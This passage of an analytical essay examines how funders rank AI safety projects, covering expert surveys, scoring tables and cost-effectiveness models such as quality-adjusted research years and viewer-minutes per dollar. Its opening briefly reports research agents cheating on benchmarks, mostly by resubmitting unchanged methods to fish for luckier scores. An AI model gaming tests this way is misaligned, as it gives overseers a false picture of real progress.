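In the same study, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The choice of starting idea may matter little when agents can test and revise quickly enough to abandon a bad one within hours. It is harder for a charity founder to abandon an idea after spending two years on it.

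Cheap testing makes it easier to mistake a lucky score for a good method. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues found, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. A funder who picks the top result from many noisy tests also faces the optimizer's curse, and should retest the winner on something new. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes earlier work in which automated testing led to better methods, but training a model to seek high scores could make its ideas less varied.

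The main limit is that the test has to measure what the funder cares about. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research involves judgements that people cannot easily check, so its results may look convincing but contain serious undetected errors. In such cases, testing more ideas could just lead the funder to pick the one with the most convincing errors. Chen and colleagues' agents also worked only on failures that people had already identified and built benchmarks for. Someone still has to decide, without a quick test, which problems deserve a benchmark.

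## AI safety ideas ranked by criteria and expert ratings

Since 2021, several groups have used scoring tables and expert ratings to decide which AI safety projects deserve funding. They have less evidence than people who rank health programmes, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a project has prevented.

### Two early attempts

The Nonlinear Fund, usually called Nonlinear, announced in 2021 that it would look for promising AI safety projects and get them started. Its co-founder Kat Woods had earlier co-founded Charity Entrepreneurship, and Nonlinear planned to use a similar spreadsheet method:

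1. Collect as many ideas as possible in a spreadsheet.
2. Choose the criteria and give each one a column, such as cost-effectiveness or flow-through effects.
3. Work through the spreadsheet, gathering evidence on how each idea does on each criterion.
4. Try to destroy each idea by looking for facts that rule it out.
5. Compare the survivors and plan how to carry them out.

Nonlinear would pay for some of the winning ideas through requests for proposals. For example, it might offer up to $200,000 to any suitable team willing to carry out a particular idea. It could therefore rank projects that nobody had started.

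The announcement described a method but included no ranked ideas, and readers questioned whether Nonlinear could rank them well. One pointed out that neither founder seemed to have a background in technical AI safety research. Woods replied that Nonlinear would focus on non-technical projects for now, ask existing AI safety organisations which ideas they wanted someone to take on, and recruit a board of machine-learning experts. She gave the example of a service that finds personal assistants for leading AI safety researchers.

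This answers only part of the objection. If an assistant saves a researcher five hours a week, the benefit depends on what the researcher does with those hours, and judging that requires technical knowledge.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities' Existential Security Team, which looked for ways to reduce the risk of human extinction and similar catastrophes, published 20 project ideas chosen from about 300. Three researchers spent about 100 hours in total, or about 20 minutes per idea. Charity Entrepreneurship spent the same time per idea in its first round of screening in 2020.

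They first collected the ideas, about 80% of them from outside the team. The three researchers then scored the ideas on a weighted factor model, at about two minutes per idea, and asked one or two trusted people in each field to comment on the best. Next, one researcher spent about half an hour on each of the top 30, and another checked the reasoning. Finally, a researcher chose which ideas to publish and picked a tentative top five:

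- better security at AI companies
- coordination between AI companies
- bringing more people into AI policy
- helping researchers move from making AI more capable to making it safer
- finding buyers for technology that protects against pandemics

The model scored the impact each idea would have if a team carried it out very well, at about the 90th percentile. Rethink Priorities chose this criterion because it expected most of its impact to come from a few extreme successes. The invented example below shows how the criterion can go wrong if the only uncertainty is how well the team does.

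| Idea | Impact | Average impact | Impact at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 units with any team | 30 | 30 |
| B | 100 units with the best 20% of teams, otherwise none | 20 | 100 |
| C | 10,000 units with the best 1% of teams, otherwise none | 100 | 0 |

The criterion ranks B first and C last, although B has the lowest average and C the highest. It rewards successes that one team in five would achieve but misses much rarer ones, which may account for most of the impact.

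Rethink Priorities estimated a 40% chance that it would drop any given idea after another 5 to 10 hours of research, about the rate in its previous round. At that rate, it would keep an average of 12 of the 20 ideas. If the outcomes are independent, there is only an 8% chance that it would keep all of the top five. Checking all 20 would have taken 100 to 200 hours, at least as long as all the team's work so far.

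One of the top five ideas, a proposed coordination project, also became outdated quickly. Soon after the list came out, leading AI companies announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that seemed to have the same aim. A team member then wrote that the idea was probably less tractable and less neglected than before.

The team planned to study a few AI projects more closely in 2023 and possibly help founders start them. It did not publish the scores because it feared that readers would trust a ranked list from a respected organisation too much. That is a reasonable worry about two-minute scores, but it left readers who disagreed with the list unable to tell which score explained the disagreement.

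### Comparing nine grants

Nuño Sempere's first test of paired comparison, in March 2022, showed how often researchers' ratios contradict one another. *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* describes a longer procedure he tried that September. Six researchers compared nine grants, including $100,000 to the research group AI Impacts and $1,145,000 to the University of California, Berkeley. Some of the grants' results were already visible.

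Sempere asked the researchers to estimate the counterfactual value of each grant, not the value of the project it paid for. Most of them made two sets of estimates. For the first, they compared grants in pairs using an app. For the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, then compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. After seeing both sets side by side, they gave a best guess. They then held an hour-long discussion and divided about 100 units of value among the grants.

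When the same person valued the same grant with both methods, the two 90% ranges often didn't overlap. For example, one method might give 10 to 100 units and the other 500 to 1,000.

Many of the researchers thought that a single grant had produced most of the value. One researcher attributed 71% of the total value to a grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, 3.3 times as much as to the next most valuable grant.

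After the discussion, the researchers' ranges mostly overlapped. Sempere treats this as only weak evidence of accuracy, because people may agree because they shared facts or because they felt social pressure. Wide ranges can also easily overlap. For one grant, all six ranges include the values from 48 to 54, but the widest runs from 0.1 to 1,000, and another goes down to −16, meaning the grant may have done harm.

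The experiment took 20 to 40 hours, or roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere estimated that the equivalent of half to two full-time staff could evaluate all 300 to 1,000 grants that effective altruist funders make each year. For important decisions, he recommended slower methods, such as modelling how a grant leads to its result.

He sketched such a model for the Oxford group, GovAI. He assumed a 12% chance that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) before 2030. If someone does, he put the chance that it happens in Britain at 30% and, in that case, the chance that the company DeepMind builds it at 90%. He assumed that GovAI's work would then raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%.

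Multiplying these gives 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 5, or a 0.16 percentage-point reduction in existential risk. Sempere reported 0.081, about half as much. He then replaced the single numbers with ranges and reported 0.52, but those ranges give an average of only about 0.05. Readers can find these slips because he wrote the model out, but they could hardly check a researcher's impression that one grant was 3.3 times as good as another.

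### A survey of 105 research areas

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked in *Expert Survey* which technical research a funder should support next. They invited 515 researchers, many of them authors of relevant papers, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents chose the categories they knew best from a list of 20, then rated areas within them. The 105 areas averaged about five assessments each.

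For each area, respondents answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) for two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

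O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings for either statement and ranked the other 76. These were the top five, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
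| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Three people rated the top area, and all gave it 5 for importance. If one of them had given it 4, it would have scored 19.83 and come third. If one had given it 3, it would have scored 18.42 and come sixth. Nine people rated the monitoring of AI agents, so it would stay fourth if one of their importance ratings were a point lower. Yoshida and colleagues recommended 45 to 55 scorers for a stable ranking, far more than rated either area.

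The three highest and three lowest areas in the ranking each had only three or four ratings per statement. Areas with few ratings tend to end up at the extremes because one or two unusual answers can move their averages a long way.

Shrinkage can correct for this. Suppose each area gets five imaginary ratings for each statement, all equal to the average across the 76 areas (about 3.8 for importance and 3.5 for tractability). Monitoring AI agents then ties for first place at 17.3 with detecting hidden abilities, which was originally sixth and had 16 ratings. Forecasting new abilities falls to 16.3. Five is arbitrary, but even two imaginary ratings would put monitoring first.

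O'Brien and colleagues also list 15 "most promising" areas, which are supposed to average at least 4 for both importance and tractability. The areas ranked 11th and 12th do not qualify because their tractability scores are 3.86 and 3.50. Exactly 15 areas do qualify, including those ranked 16th and 19th, which the list omits.

All the areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy had too few ratings to rank, so the survey gives no evidence for or against funding them. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% specialised in computer science or machine learning, and only one worked mainly for a government.

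A promise score is also a poor measure of how much good an area could do. Someone who thinks the research could prevent an accident that kills 200 people may strongly agree with the importance statement, but someone who thinks it could prevent human extinction cannot give a higher rating. Multiplying the scores also does not rule out useless research, because the lowest rating is 1, not 0.

The tractability statement disadvantages long or expensive programmes. Research on access control, which limits who can reach a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), scored 4.75 for importance, the joint third-highest. But it scored 2.75 for tractability and came 44th overall. If respondents had rated a larger, longer programme at 4.25 for tractability, access control would have scored 20.19 and tied for third overall.

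A ten-year programme with no measurable results after two years should do badly on this test, however much it would eventually achieve. O'Brien and colleagues chose the test to help with near-term decisions, and it is sensible for a funder with about $10 million. They list access control and similar areas separately as candidates for larger programmes. A funder with $500 million would need a new survey about larger sums, because the existing ratings don't measure how quickly each area's prospects improve with more money.

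### Importance and cost-effectiveness in AI security

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later ranked only security projects, once by importance and once by cost-effectiveness. The team came from the AI security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and several other organisations.

Five expert interviews helped them draw up a list of 60 projects. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society added more at a workshop and rated the projects for importance. Seven other experts rated the effort each project would take. Two researchers counted existing efforts that were large enough to make substantial progress on each one. The final list had 68 projects, and the formula was:

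cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A new effort gets all the credit if nobody else is working on the project, half if one other group is, and a tenth if nine are. This is a simple way to allow for neglectedness, but it counts a small group's work the same as a large company's programme. It also misses work that governments and companies keep secret, as Gekker and colleagues acknowledge.

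Before averaging the importance ratings, they converted the scale of 1 to 5 into values of −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions the experts had seen. The two rankings differ greatly, as these six projects show:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Public hub of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
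| Specifications for expert red-teaming (simulated attacks that look for weaknesses) | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Sharing government intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Confidential computing, which protects data and model weights during use | 42.73 | 0.02 |

The deterrence strategy ranks first for importance, with more than five times the hub's score, but the hub ranks first for cost-effectiveness, with about 13 times the strategy's score. In the formula, the strategy is therefore almost 70 times as costly as the hub, after allowing for existing efforts.

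Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes the most cost-effective projects as foundations that the field still lacks, such as shared resources and ways to respond to incidents. The most important projects tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research. A small team choosing one project should give more weight to cost-effectiveness. A government might pay for the hub first, but it would still have nearly all its budget left for projects that could do more good in total.

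Converting the ratings to a scale from −10 to 100 makes both first places depend heavily on individual raters. The hub's published average and standard deviations fit only one set of ratings: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. After conversion, those twelve ratings total 105 points, 100 of them from the single 5. If that rater had given a 4 instead, the hub's importance would have been 1.25 and its cost-effectiveness about 0.33, too low for the top ten.

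The deterrence strategy's figures are consistent with nine ratings, including four 5s. Changing one 5 to a 4 would move the strategy from first to seventh for importance. On the original scale, the strategy averaged 4.0, while confidential computing averaged about 4.4.

The conversion is still reasonable in principle, because if a 5 means ten times as important as a 4, averaging the original ratings would understate the best projects. But the converted averages depend so heavily on the number of 5s that a panel this small cannot rank the projects reliably.

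The list of the ten most cost-effective priorities also leaves out the auditing protocols, which had the second-highest score, because they already appear among the ten most important. A funder who reads only that list would miss a project that did well on both measures.

Irregular sells audits and red-teaming, so it could profit if funders follow the recommendations. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether it had influenced the work. The experts' ratings determined the ranking, but Irregular's researchers helped design the process.

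The exercises agree on some points despite their small panels. The survey's respondents also rated confidential computing as very important (4.57) but harder to make progress on (3.43), and Rethink Priorities had included security at AI companies in its top five. This agreement is more persuasive than the exact order of any ranking, although the groups were not fully independent. Jam Kraprayoon worked on both the 2023 list and the survey, and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research advised on the survey and co-wrote the security agenda.

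### Screening for work that may speed up AI

Some AI safety research can also make AI more capable, which may lead to dangerous systems sooner. One respondent to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues raised this worry about forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area. If researchers learn which abilities appear as models grow, developers may use that knowledge to build more powerful models.

A ranking cannot show that a project does more harm than good if the lowest possible score is positive. The survey's lowest rating is 1, so even a harmful area gets a positive score. The security agenda gives its lowest rating a value of −10, but ten such ratings are needed to cancel a single rating of 5. Sempere allowed negative values without a fixed limit, and his researchers disagreed about how much harm grants could have done. Negative values also disrupted his calculations because he combined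 estimates with a geometric mean, which does not work when some numbers are negative.

Rethink Priorities included a separate item for downside risk in its weighted factor model. An item like this can easily have too little influence. If it has 10% of the weight, an idea that scores 0 on it and 9 on everything else still gets 8.1 out of 10. A funder who thinks the harm could exceed the benefit should estimate both and subtract the harm from the benefit, or reject any idea that scores below a minimum on this item.

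The team also asked specialists to comment on the ideas and attached warnings to some of them. One idea was to lend engineers to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend. Rethink Priorities warned that the founders would need to choose their partners carefully and understand alignment well, because this work is hard to separate from work that makes AI more capable. It left some of its most promising ideas off the public list because they were confidential, sensitive or particularly risky. This keeps risky ideas from spreading but also prevents outsiders from pointing out dangers the team missed.

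Nonlinear planned to have a panel of advisers check its ideas for risks. Woods said she had recently dropped a project because some experts were worried about it, although their reasons had not convinced her. A commenter supported this caution by citing the "unilateralist's curse", in which a harmful project goes ahead if just one of the people able to launch it misjudges it. If ten funders each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is a 65% chance that at least one will fund it.

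Giving every adviser a veto makes it more likely that good projects will be rejected. If ten advisers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a good project, there is a 65% chance that at least one will block it. Requiring two or three objections would save many good projects, but it would also let some harmful ones through. The best rule depends on how much worse it is to fund a harmful project than to reject a good one.

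Screening projects very strictly for side effects on capabilities may also be a mistake because so few people work on safety. Rethink Priorities thought there might be as many as 300 researchers making AI more capable for every one making it safer. At that ratio, if a project adds the equivalent of one researcher to each side, the percentage increase in safety work is 300 times the percentage increase in capabilities work. This is a good reason to tolerate small side effects, but it doesn't justify a discovery that lets every company build much more powerful systems.

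A funder can sometimes reduce the harm by changing the project instead of rejecting it. The respondent who worried about forecasting new abilities suggested helping independent researchers and academic laboratories work with leading models. Suppose publishing a forecasting method openly would do 10 units of good and 4 of harm, while sharing it only with selected researchers would do 8 units of good and 1 of harm. The restricted version is better because its net benefit is 7 units instead of 6, even though it does less for safety research.

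## Cost-effectiveness models of AI safety work

A few people have built explicit models of AI safety work to estimate how much good the next dollar would do, which a rating of 4 out of 5 for importance does not measure. Each had to choose what to count. Most donors care about the risk of catastrophe, but estimating how much a project reduces that risk requires bold assumptions. Modelers can instead count a more immediate result, such as years of research or minutes of attention, and leave donors to judge its value.

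### Estimating the fall in risk

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ways to decide how much a funder should pay for a reduction in existential risk. It describes randomised trials as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely, but a direct estimate as feasible "with effort".

*Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (Neyman, 2025) estimates the effect of donating to a political campaign. Bores, who wrote a New York law on AI safety, was running for Congress. The post estimates that $85,000 to $105,000 in donations would raise his chance of winning by one percentage point, and that a win would reduce existential risk by two basis points (0.02 percentage points). Reducing risk by one basis point would then cost $85,000 ÷ (0.01 × 2) to $105,000 ÷ (0.01 × 2), or roughly $4 million to $5 million. A reader who did this calculation said they had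 seen $100 million per basis point used as the maximum cost for a good bet.

Past elections give some evidence of how money affects votes, but there is no similar evidence that a win would reduce risk by two basis points. If a win reduced risk by only a tenth of a basis point, the price would be about $100 million and the donation would barely meet the bar. The same reader thought public calculations this thorough were extremely rare. In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) set out to check Neyman's work and argued that more people should check one another's estimates.

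### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, commissioned models of programmes that draw people into AI safety research. The modellers counted research instead of reductions in risk because they could at least ask how many people a programme reached and what those people went on to study. This also meant they did not have to guess how much a year of research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

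Their unit was the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). The QARYs one person produces are:

researcher weight × ability × the sum over 60 years of (time on research × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

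A professor has a weight of 10, a scientist 1, and an engineer or PhD student 0.1. Relevance is measured against adversarial robustness, so a topic ten times as relevant has a relevance of 10. A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs its participants produce, minus the number they would have produced without it.

The models' simplest example is a $100,000 programme for 100 scientists. Each scientist shifts 1% of their research over the next 60 years from irrelevant topics to adversarial robustness. Without discounting, the programme produces 0.6 QARYs per scientist (60 × 0.01) and 60 in total, or 600 per $1 million.

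These were the estimates for real programmes, with the cost of simply paying a researcher for comparison:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs added | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Paying a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
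| Paying a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference, and trojans are hidden flaws that someone plants in a model and can trigger later. The scientist scores 84 in a single year because the modellers assumed someone ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two gives 100, which discounting and productivity reduce to 84.

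### Why the cheapest programme came first

The social's lead in cost-effectiveness comes mostly from its low cost per participant, about $15, compared with $200 for the workshop and $300 for the competition. At an early stage of the modelling, when every participant in these three programmes was counted as worth 0.6 QARYs, the estimate for the social was already 34,000 QARYs per $1 million, against 3,100 for the workshop and 1,800 for the competition.

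The social's estimated cost is so small that it could be badly wrong if the budget left out some staff time or the use of a room. If the true cost were $52,000, the social would score 2,900 QARYs per $1 million and fall below the workshop. A funder also could not turn $1 million into 29,000 QARYs, because a conference can hold only so many socials. The modellers acknowledged that socials scale poorly and did not conclude that CAIS should stop running workshops or competitions.

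One of their hypothetical programmes better indicates the effect of additional funding. Cutting $75,000 of prize money from the workshop would lower its benefit from 360 QARYs to 250. The last $75,000 therefore buys 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, which is less than half the workshop's average.

The relevance of research topics matters at least as much as cost, and the modellers had little evidence about it. They asked people who ran such programmes to guess what participants studied before and afterwards. For the trojan competition, they assumed that most participants would later move 2% of their research to trojans, which raised the average relevance of their research from 5.05 to 5.15. They also imagined a competition about stopping AI systems from seeking power, a topic they rated ten times as relevant as trojans. The same 2% shift would produce 490 QARYs instead of 26, even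 with a smaller prize. They admitted that two plausible views about relevance could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold.

### What readers questioned

As far as one reader of the code for the social could tell, it assumed that attending raised the relevance of a person's research by about 25%, from 0.206 to 0.257. This worked out at about half a QARY per attendee, or six months of a scientist's work, which the reader found surprising for a social event. The modellers had counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as an attendee. The code also seemed to divide a total by 400 attendees, although the model's expected attendance was about 312.

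Other readers asked where the weights for professors and students came from, and which inputs reflected evidence from the programmes rather than CAIS's opinions. One reader could not find the funded scientist's tenfold ability in the parameter files, which set every ability to 1. The modellers had acknowledged that most of the inputs were second-hand guesses made after a moment's thought, which they then adjusted to be consistent with one another.

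Atlas's last-place ranking may understate its value. Its organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, although the modellers tried to compensate by choosing optimistic figures. More importantly, Atlas also taught general reasoning skills, whereas QARYs measure only technical research on AI safety. A programme that persuaded a senator to support safety rules would score zero QARYs for that work.

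### Research now or later

The modellers assumed that research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay. An undergraduate about to start their third year might finish a PhD in eight years. One year of research now is therefore worth about six years of research done at that point (1 ÷ 0.8⁸ ≈ 6).

Their reason was that young fields grow quickly and early researchers influence those who follow. They suggested that if work on understanding the inside of neural networks had begun a year earlier, the field might now have 20% more researchers. They thought even a discount rate of 30% a year was plausible, which would make one research year now worth about 17 research years eight years from now.

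Other people think the most useful safety research needs more advanced models to study. Someone who believes that research gains 20% in value each year would exchange one year of research now for 0.23 of a year (1 ÷ 1.2⁸) done eight years from now. Relative to research today, the future graduate's research is about 26 times less valuable under the modellers' default than under this view.

Programmes for students are therefore much more sensitive to the discount rate than programmes for working researchers. Before the modellers adjusted for time, productivity and people leaving the field, they estimated 18,000 QARYs per $1 million for undergraduate stipends and 5,500 for the trojan competition. The adjustments, mostly the time discount, reduced these estimates to 340 and 390. Changing the discount rate never changed the ranking of the social, workshop and competition, because all three aim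 to influence research immediately.

### Counting minutes of attention

Much AI safety work produces no research at all. In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen ranked video channels about AI safety as a first step toward a "GiveWell for AI safety". Austin Chen works at Manifund, a platform where donors fund charitable projects, and Abramovitch recommends grants there. They started with videos because data on costs and audiences were relatively easy to get. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, measures a channel's output in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes:

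views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

Where creators did not supply their own data, he assumed that people watched 33% of each video. The three quality factors are:

- **Audience:** how much it matters that these people are watching. A random person counts as 1, and most audiences should fall between 1 and 10.
- **Fidelity:** how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber.
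- **Alignment:** how close the message is to the one the donor wants to spread, from 1 down to −1 for the exact opposite.

Abramovitch then divided the total by the cost, including the value of unpaid time, after subtracting income from adverts and sponsors. Good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. The best results came from channels that earned money and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes. He compared these figures with paying people the world's average wage to watch, which would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, or paying YouTube to promote a video, which would buy about 8.

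The comparison favours the channels, because their figure includes the quality factors and the figures of 10 and 8 do not. On Abramovitch's inputs, Miles's channel produced about 32 minutes per dollar before these factors and about 380 after them, entirely because Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a weight of 12. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, mostly at a venue and a social event in San Francisco, which AI safety YouTubers they knew. Everyone mentioned Miles, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. This is some evidence that his videos influence people, but it comes from a place with unusually many AI safety researchers, and Miles was also one of the first people to make such videos.

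### Disputed data

The comments on a second copy of the ranking, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, show how much the results depend on the cost estimates and on which videos are counted. Abramovitch had assumed a total cost of $1 million for Miles, but Miles replied that he had received about $300,000 in grants. The ranking also left out the popular videos he made for another channel. He calculated that it understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Austin Chen thought the $1 million was meant to include pay Miles had given up. If so, only the missing videos need correcting, which would multiply Miles's score by about four.

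Michaël Trazzi, another of the creators ranked, pointed out that the estimate for his TikTok clips used far too little watch time. With the right figure and Abramovitch's view of the costs, the clips produced 160 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of 18. The two still disagreed about quality, for which Abramovitch had given the clips an overall factor of 0.1 and Trazzi argued for 1, so the final score could be 16 or 160. Trazzi had an interest in a higher score, but he gave evidence for it, including that 88% of his viewers were over 25.

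The ranking covers only channels that lasted long enough to be worth ranking. If half of all new channels fail, a donor who funds a new one should expect about half the cost-effectiveness of those that succeed. Abramovitch also acknowledged that he had measured average rather than marginal cost-effectiveness.

### Is watching the right thing to measure?

One commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bednets a charity distributes. Nets matter because they prevent malaria, and viewing matters only if it leads people to act. Dickens objected that the hundredth minute someone watches probably matters far less than the first. His ranking of the channels by views per dollar put Trazzi's TikTok clips first with 217, six times as many as the next channel. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a one-minute video, and expected the value of extra minutes to fall only slightly.

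Trazzi (2025), in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, accepts the three quality factors but proposes counting actions instead of minutes. His main example is a video by the channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their political representatives. It had at most 80,000 views and led to more than 2,000 emails, at least one for every 40 views. Trazzi believes that a video by a larger channel, made with the same campaign group, led to far fewer emails from 1.4 million views. His formula multiplies quality-adjusted views by the share that lead to an action, then by factors for originality and for how much the field needs that type of video.

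Counting actions is better for a donor who wants people to email politicians, but it would miss the three people who chose their careers because of Miles. Trazzi recognises that a career change may take years and many videos, and he suggests comparing creators only with others who serve the same purpose, such as introducing newcomers to the subject or informing people already in the field. A donor would still have to decide which purpose needs the money most.

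Surveys can measure whether media work changes people's minds, an outcome between seeing the material and acting on it. The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, surveyed people about its articles and videos. On average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI could cause human extinction and still held their new view later. Its founder estimated that its media work had persuaded about 1.8 million people, but warned that the audience figures, mostly based on circulation, might be too high.

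### Aligning AI to animal welfare

Models can also compare two kinds of AI safety work without estimating the total benefit of either. *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general* (Dickens, 2026) estimates whether a dollar does more to solve alignment or to make sure that an aligned AI treats animals well. In this model, "alignment" means getting a superintelligent AI to pursue any chosen goal without a catastrophe.

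Work for animals is useful only if someone solves alignment and the resulting AI would not treat animals well anyway. Dickens built the model in Squiggle with these inputs:

- Making AI good for animals is 3 to 30 times cheaper than solving alignment (about 12 on average).
- Each dollar spent on it leads to 1 to 10 dollars' worth of work, because it attracts other people to a new field (about 4 on average). This is the field-building multiplier, and Dickens sets it to 1 for alignment, which is already well known.
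- There is a 12% chance that someone solves alignment.
- There is a 30% chance that an aligned AI would be bad for animals by default.

Multiplying the averages comes close to his main result:

12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.30 ≈ 1.7

Dickens therefore estimates that work for animals makes 1.7 times as much progress per dollar as work on alignment, with a 90% interval from 0.22 to 5.1. Progress on the two problems may not be equally valuable, so Dickens also compares how much each kind of work helps animals. By that measure, work for animals does 2.7 times as much good, because alignment work also helps animals but less directly.

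If the field-building multiplier is 1 instead of about 4, the answer reverses. The 1.7 falls to about 0.4, and alignment becomes 1.5 times as good even for animals. Dickens had no data on the multiplier and chose the range by intuition. The multiplier may be too high even if the work attracts more money, because that money would have paid for something else. If the other use would have been equally good, the multiplier should be 1.

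The model is even more sensitive to how bad the bad outcome is. Dickens assumes that an AI that is bad for animals does only 1% to 10% as much harm as a good one does good. He accepts that someone could reasonably assume 100 times as much, for example if humanity spread wild animals and their suffering through space. With a 70% chance of the good outcome and 30% of the bad one, solving alignment harms animals on average once the harm is more than about 2.3 times the good (0.7 ÷ 0.3). Work for animals would then be more cost-effective in the model, whatever the multiplier.

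Dickens calls the choice close and suspects he may have unconsciously picked inputs to match his intuition. He also took the result as a reason to prefer campaigning for a pause in AI development over work for animals. That inference relies on his earlier belief, which the model does not test, that a pause campaign is better than alignment research.

### Models that help donors choose

Donors still have few public models to consult. *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) asked for estimates of what AI safety charities achieve, and several funders explained why these would be hard to find. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy said that estimates go out of date quickly, since a research topic may lose favour within a few years and an election can change the prospects of a group that works with one party. By comparison, one of the studies GiveWell relies on took eight years from start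 to publication. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, does use cost-effectiveness estimates, but Austin Chen suggested that funders gain little by publishing theirs. The researcher Neel Nanda thought a single ranking was hopeless and proposed separate estimates for people with different assumptions about AI.

*'GiveWell for AI Safety'* describes a 20-hour attempt to evaluate AI safety charities. The attempt produced a way to classify them and a list of six that were seeking donations, but no ranking. In April 2026, Austin Chen said that Manifund had no plans for more analyses like the video ranking.

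*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* used an AI system to estimate how likely AI safety groups were to achieve a particular outcome at different levels of funding. The last column below shows the full gain divided by the larger grant.

| Group and outcome | Grants considered | Chance with no grant, the smaller and the larger | Percentage points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: two official government settings use its new materials | $150,000 and $456,000 | 43%, 47%, 52% | 2.0 |
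| PauseAI US: ten members of Congress sign its letter | $100,000 and $450,000 | 7%, 10%, 15% | 1.8 |
| Tarbell Center: two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $50,000 and $171,000 | 78%, 79%, 81% | 1.8 |
| Timaeus: two outside safety groups use or extend its methods | $150,000 and $589,000 | 46%, 47%, 49% | 0.5 |

The system estimates what extra money would change, which the video ranking did not, and donors could check its forecasts later. But the outcomes are not equally valuable, and Timaeus would be the best choice if its outcome were worth more than about four times each of the others. The system read an average of 39 pages per proposal and did not contact the applicants. Some outcomes also depend on whether officials give credit. In July 2026, FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* slightly lowered its estimate of one group's chances because governments and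 AI companies rarely give formal credit to outside safety tools.

### Which inputs have changed

Several inputs to the 2023 models now look out of date, including the discount rate. The modellers based their rate of 20% a year on the growth of the field, and noted that an earlier arrival of advanced AI would justify a higher one. A student who entered a programme in 2023 and then took a PhD might start full-time research in 2031, eight years later. If there is also a 10% chance each year that AI develops so far that further safety research comes too late, one research year now would be worth about 14 in eight years, compared with six with the 20% rate alone. However, the modellers expected research on deception and power-seeking to become more relevant once AI agents were common, which is a reason to value some later work more highly.

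Money is less scarce too. Manifund (2026) counts 189 grants worth $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund in 2025, and 75 worth $240.6 million so far in 2026. If returns are logarithmic, doubling a field's funding halves the value of an extra dollar. But the average grant has grown from $1.7 million to $3.2 million, and *Regranting in 2026* (2026) warns that funders may be unable to choose projects fast enough to keep up. Small projects could therefore still be neglected even if the field as a whole is not.

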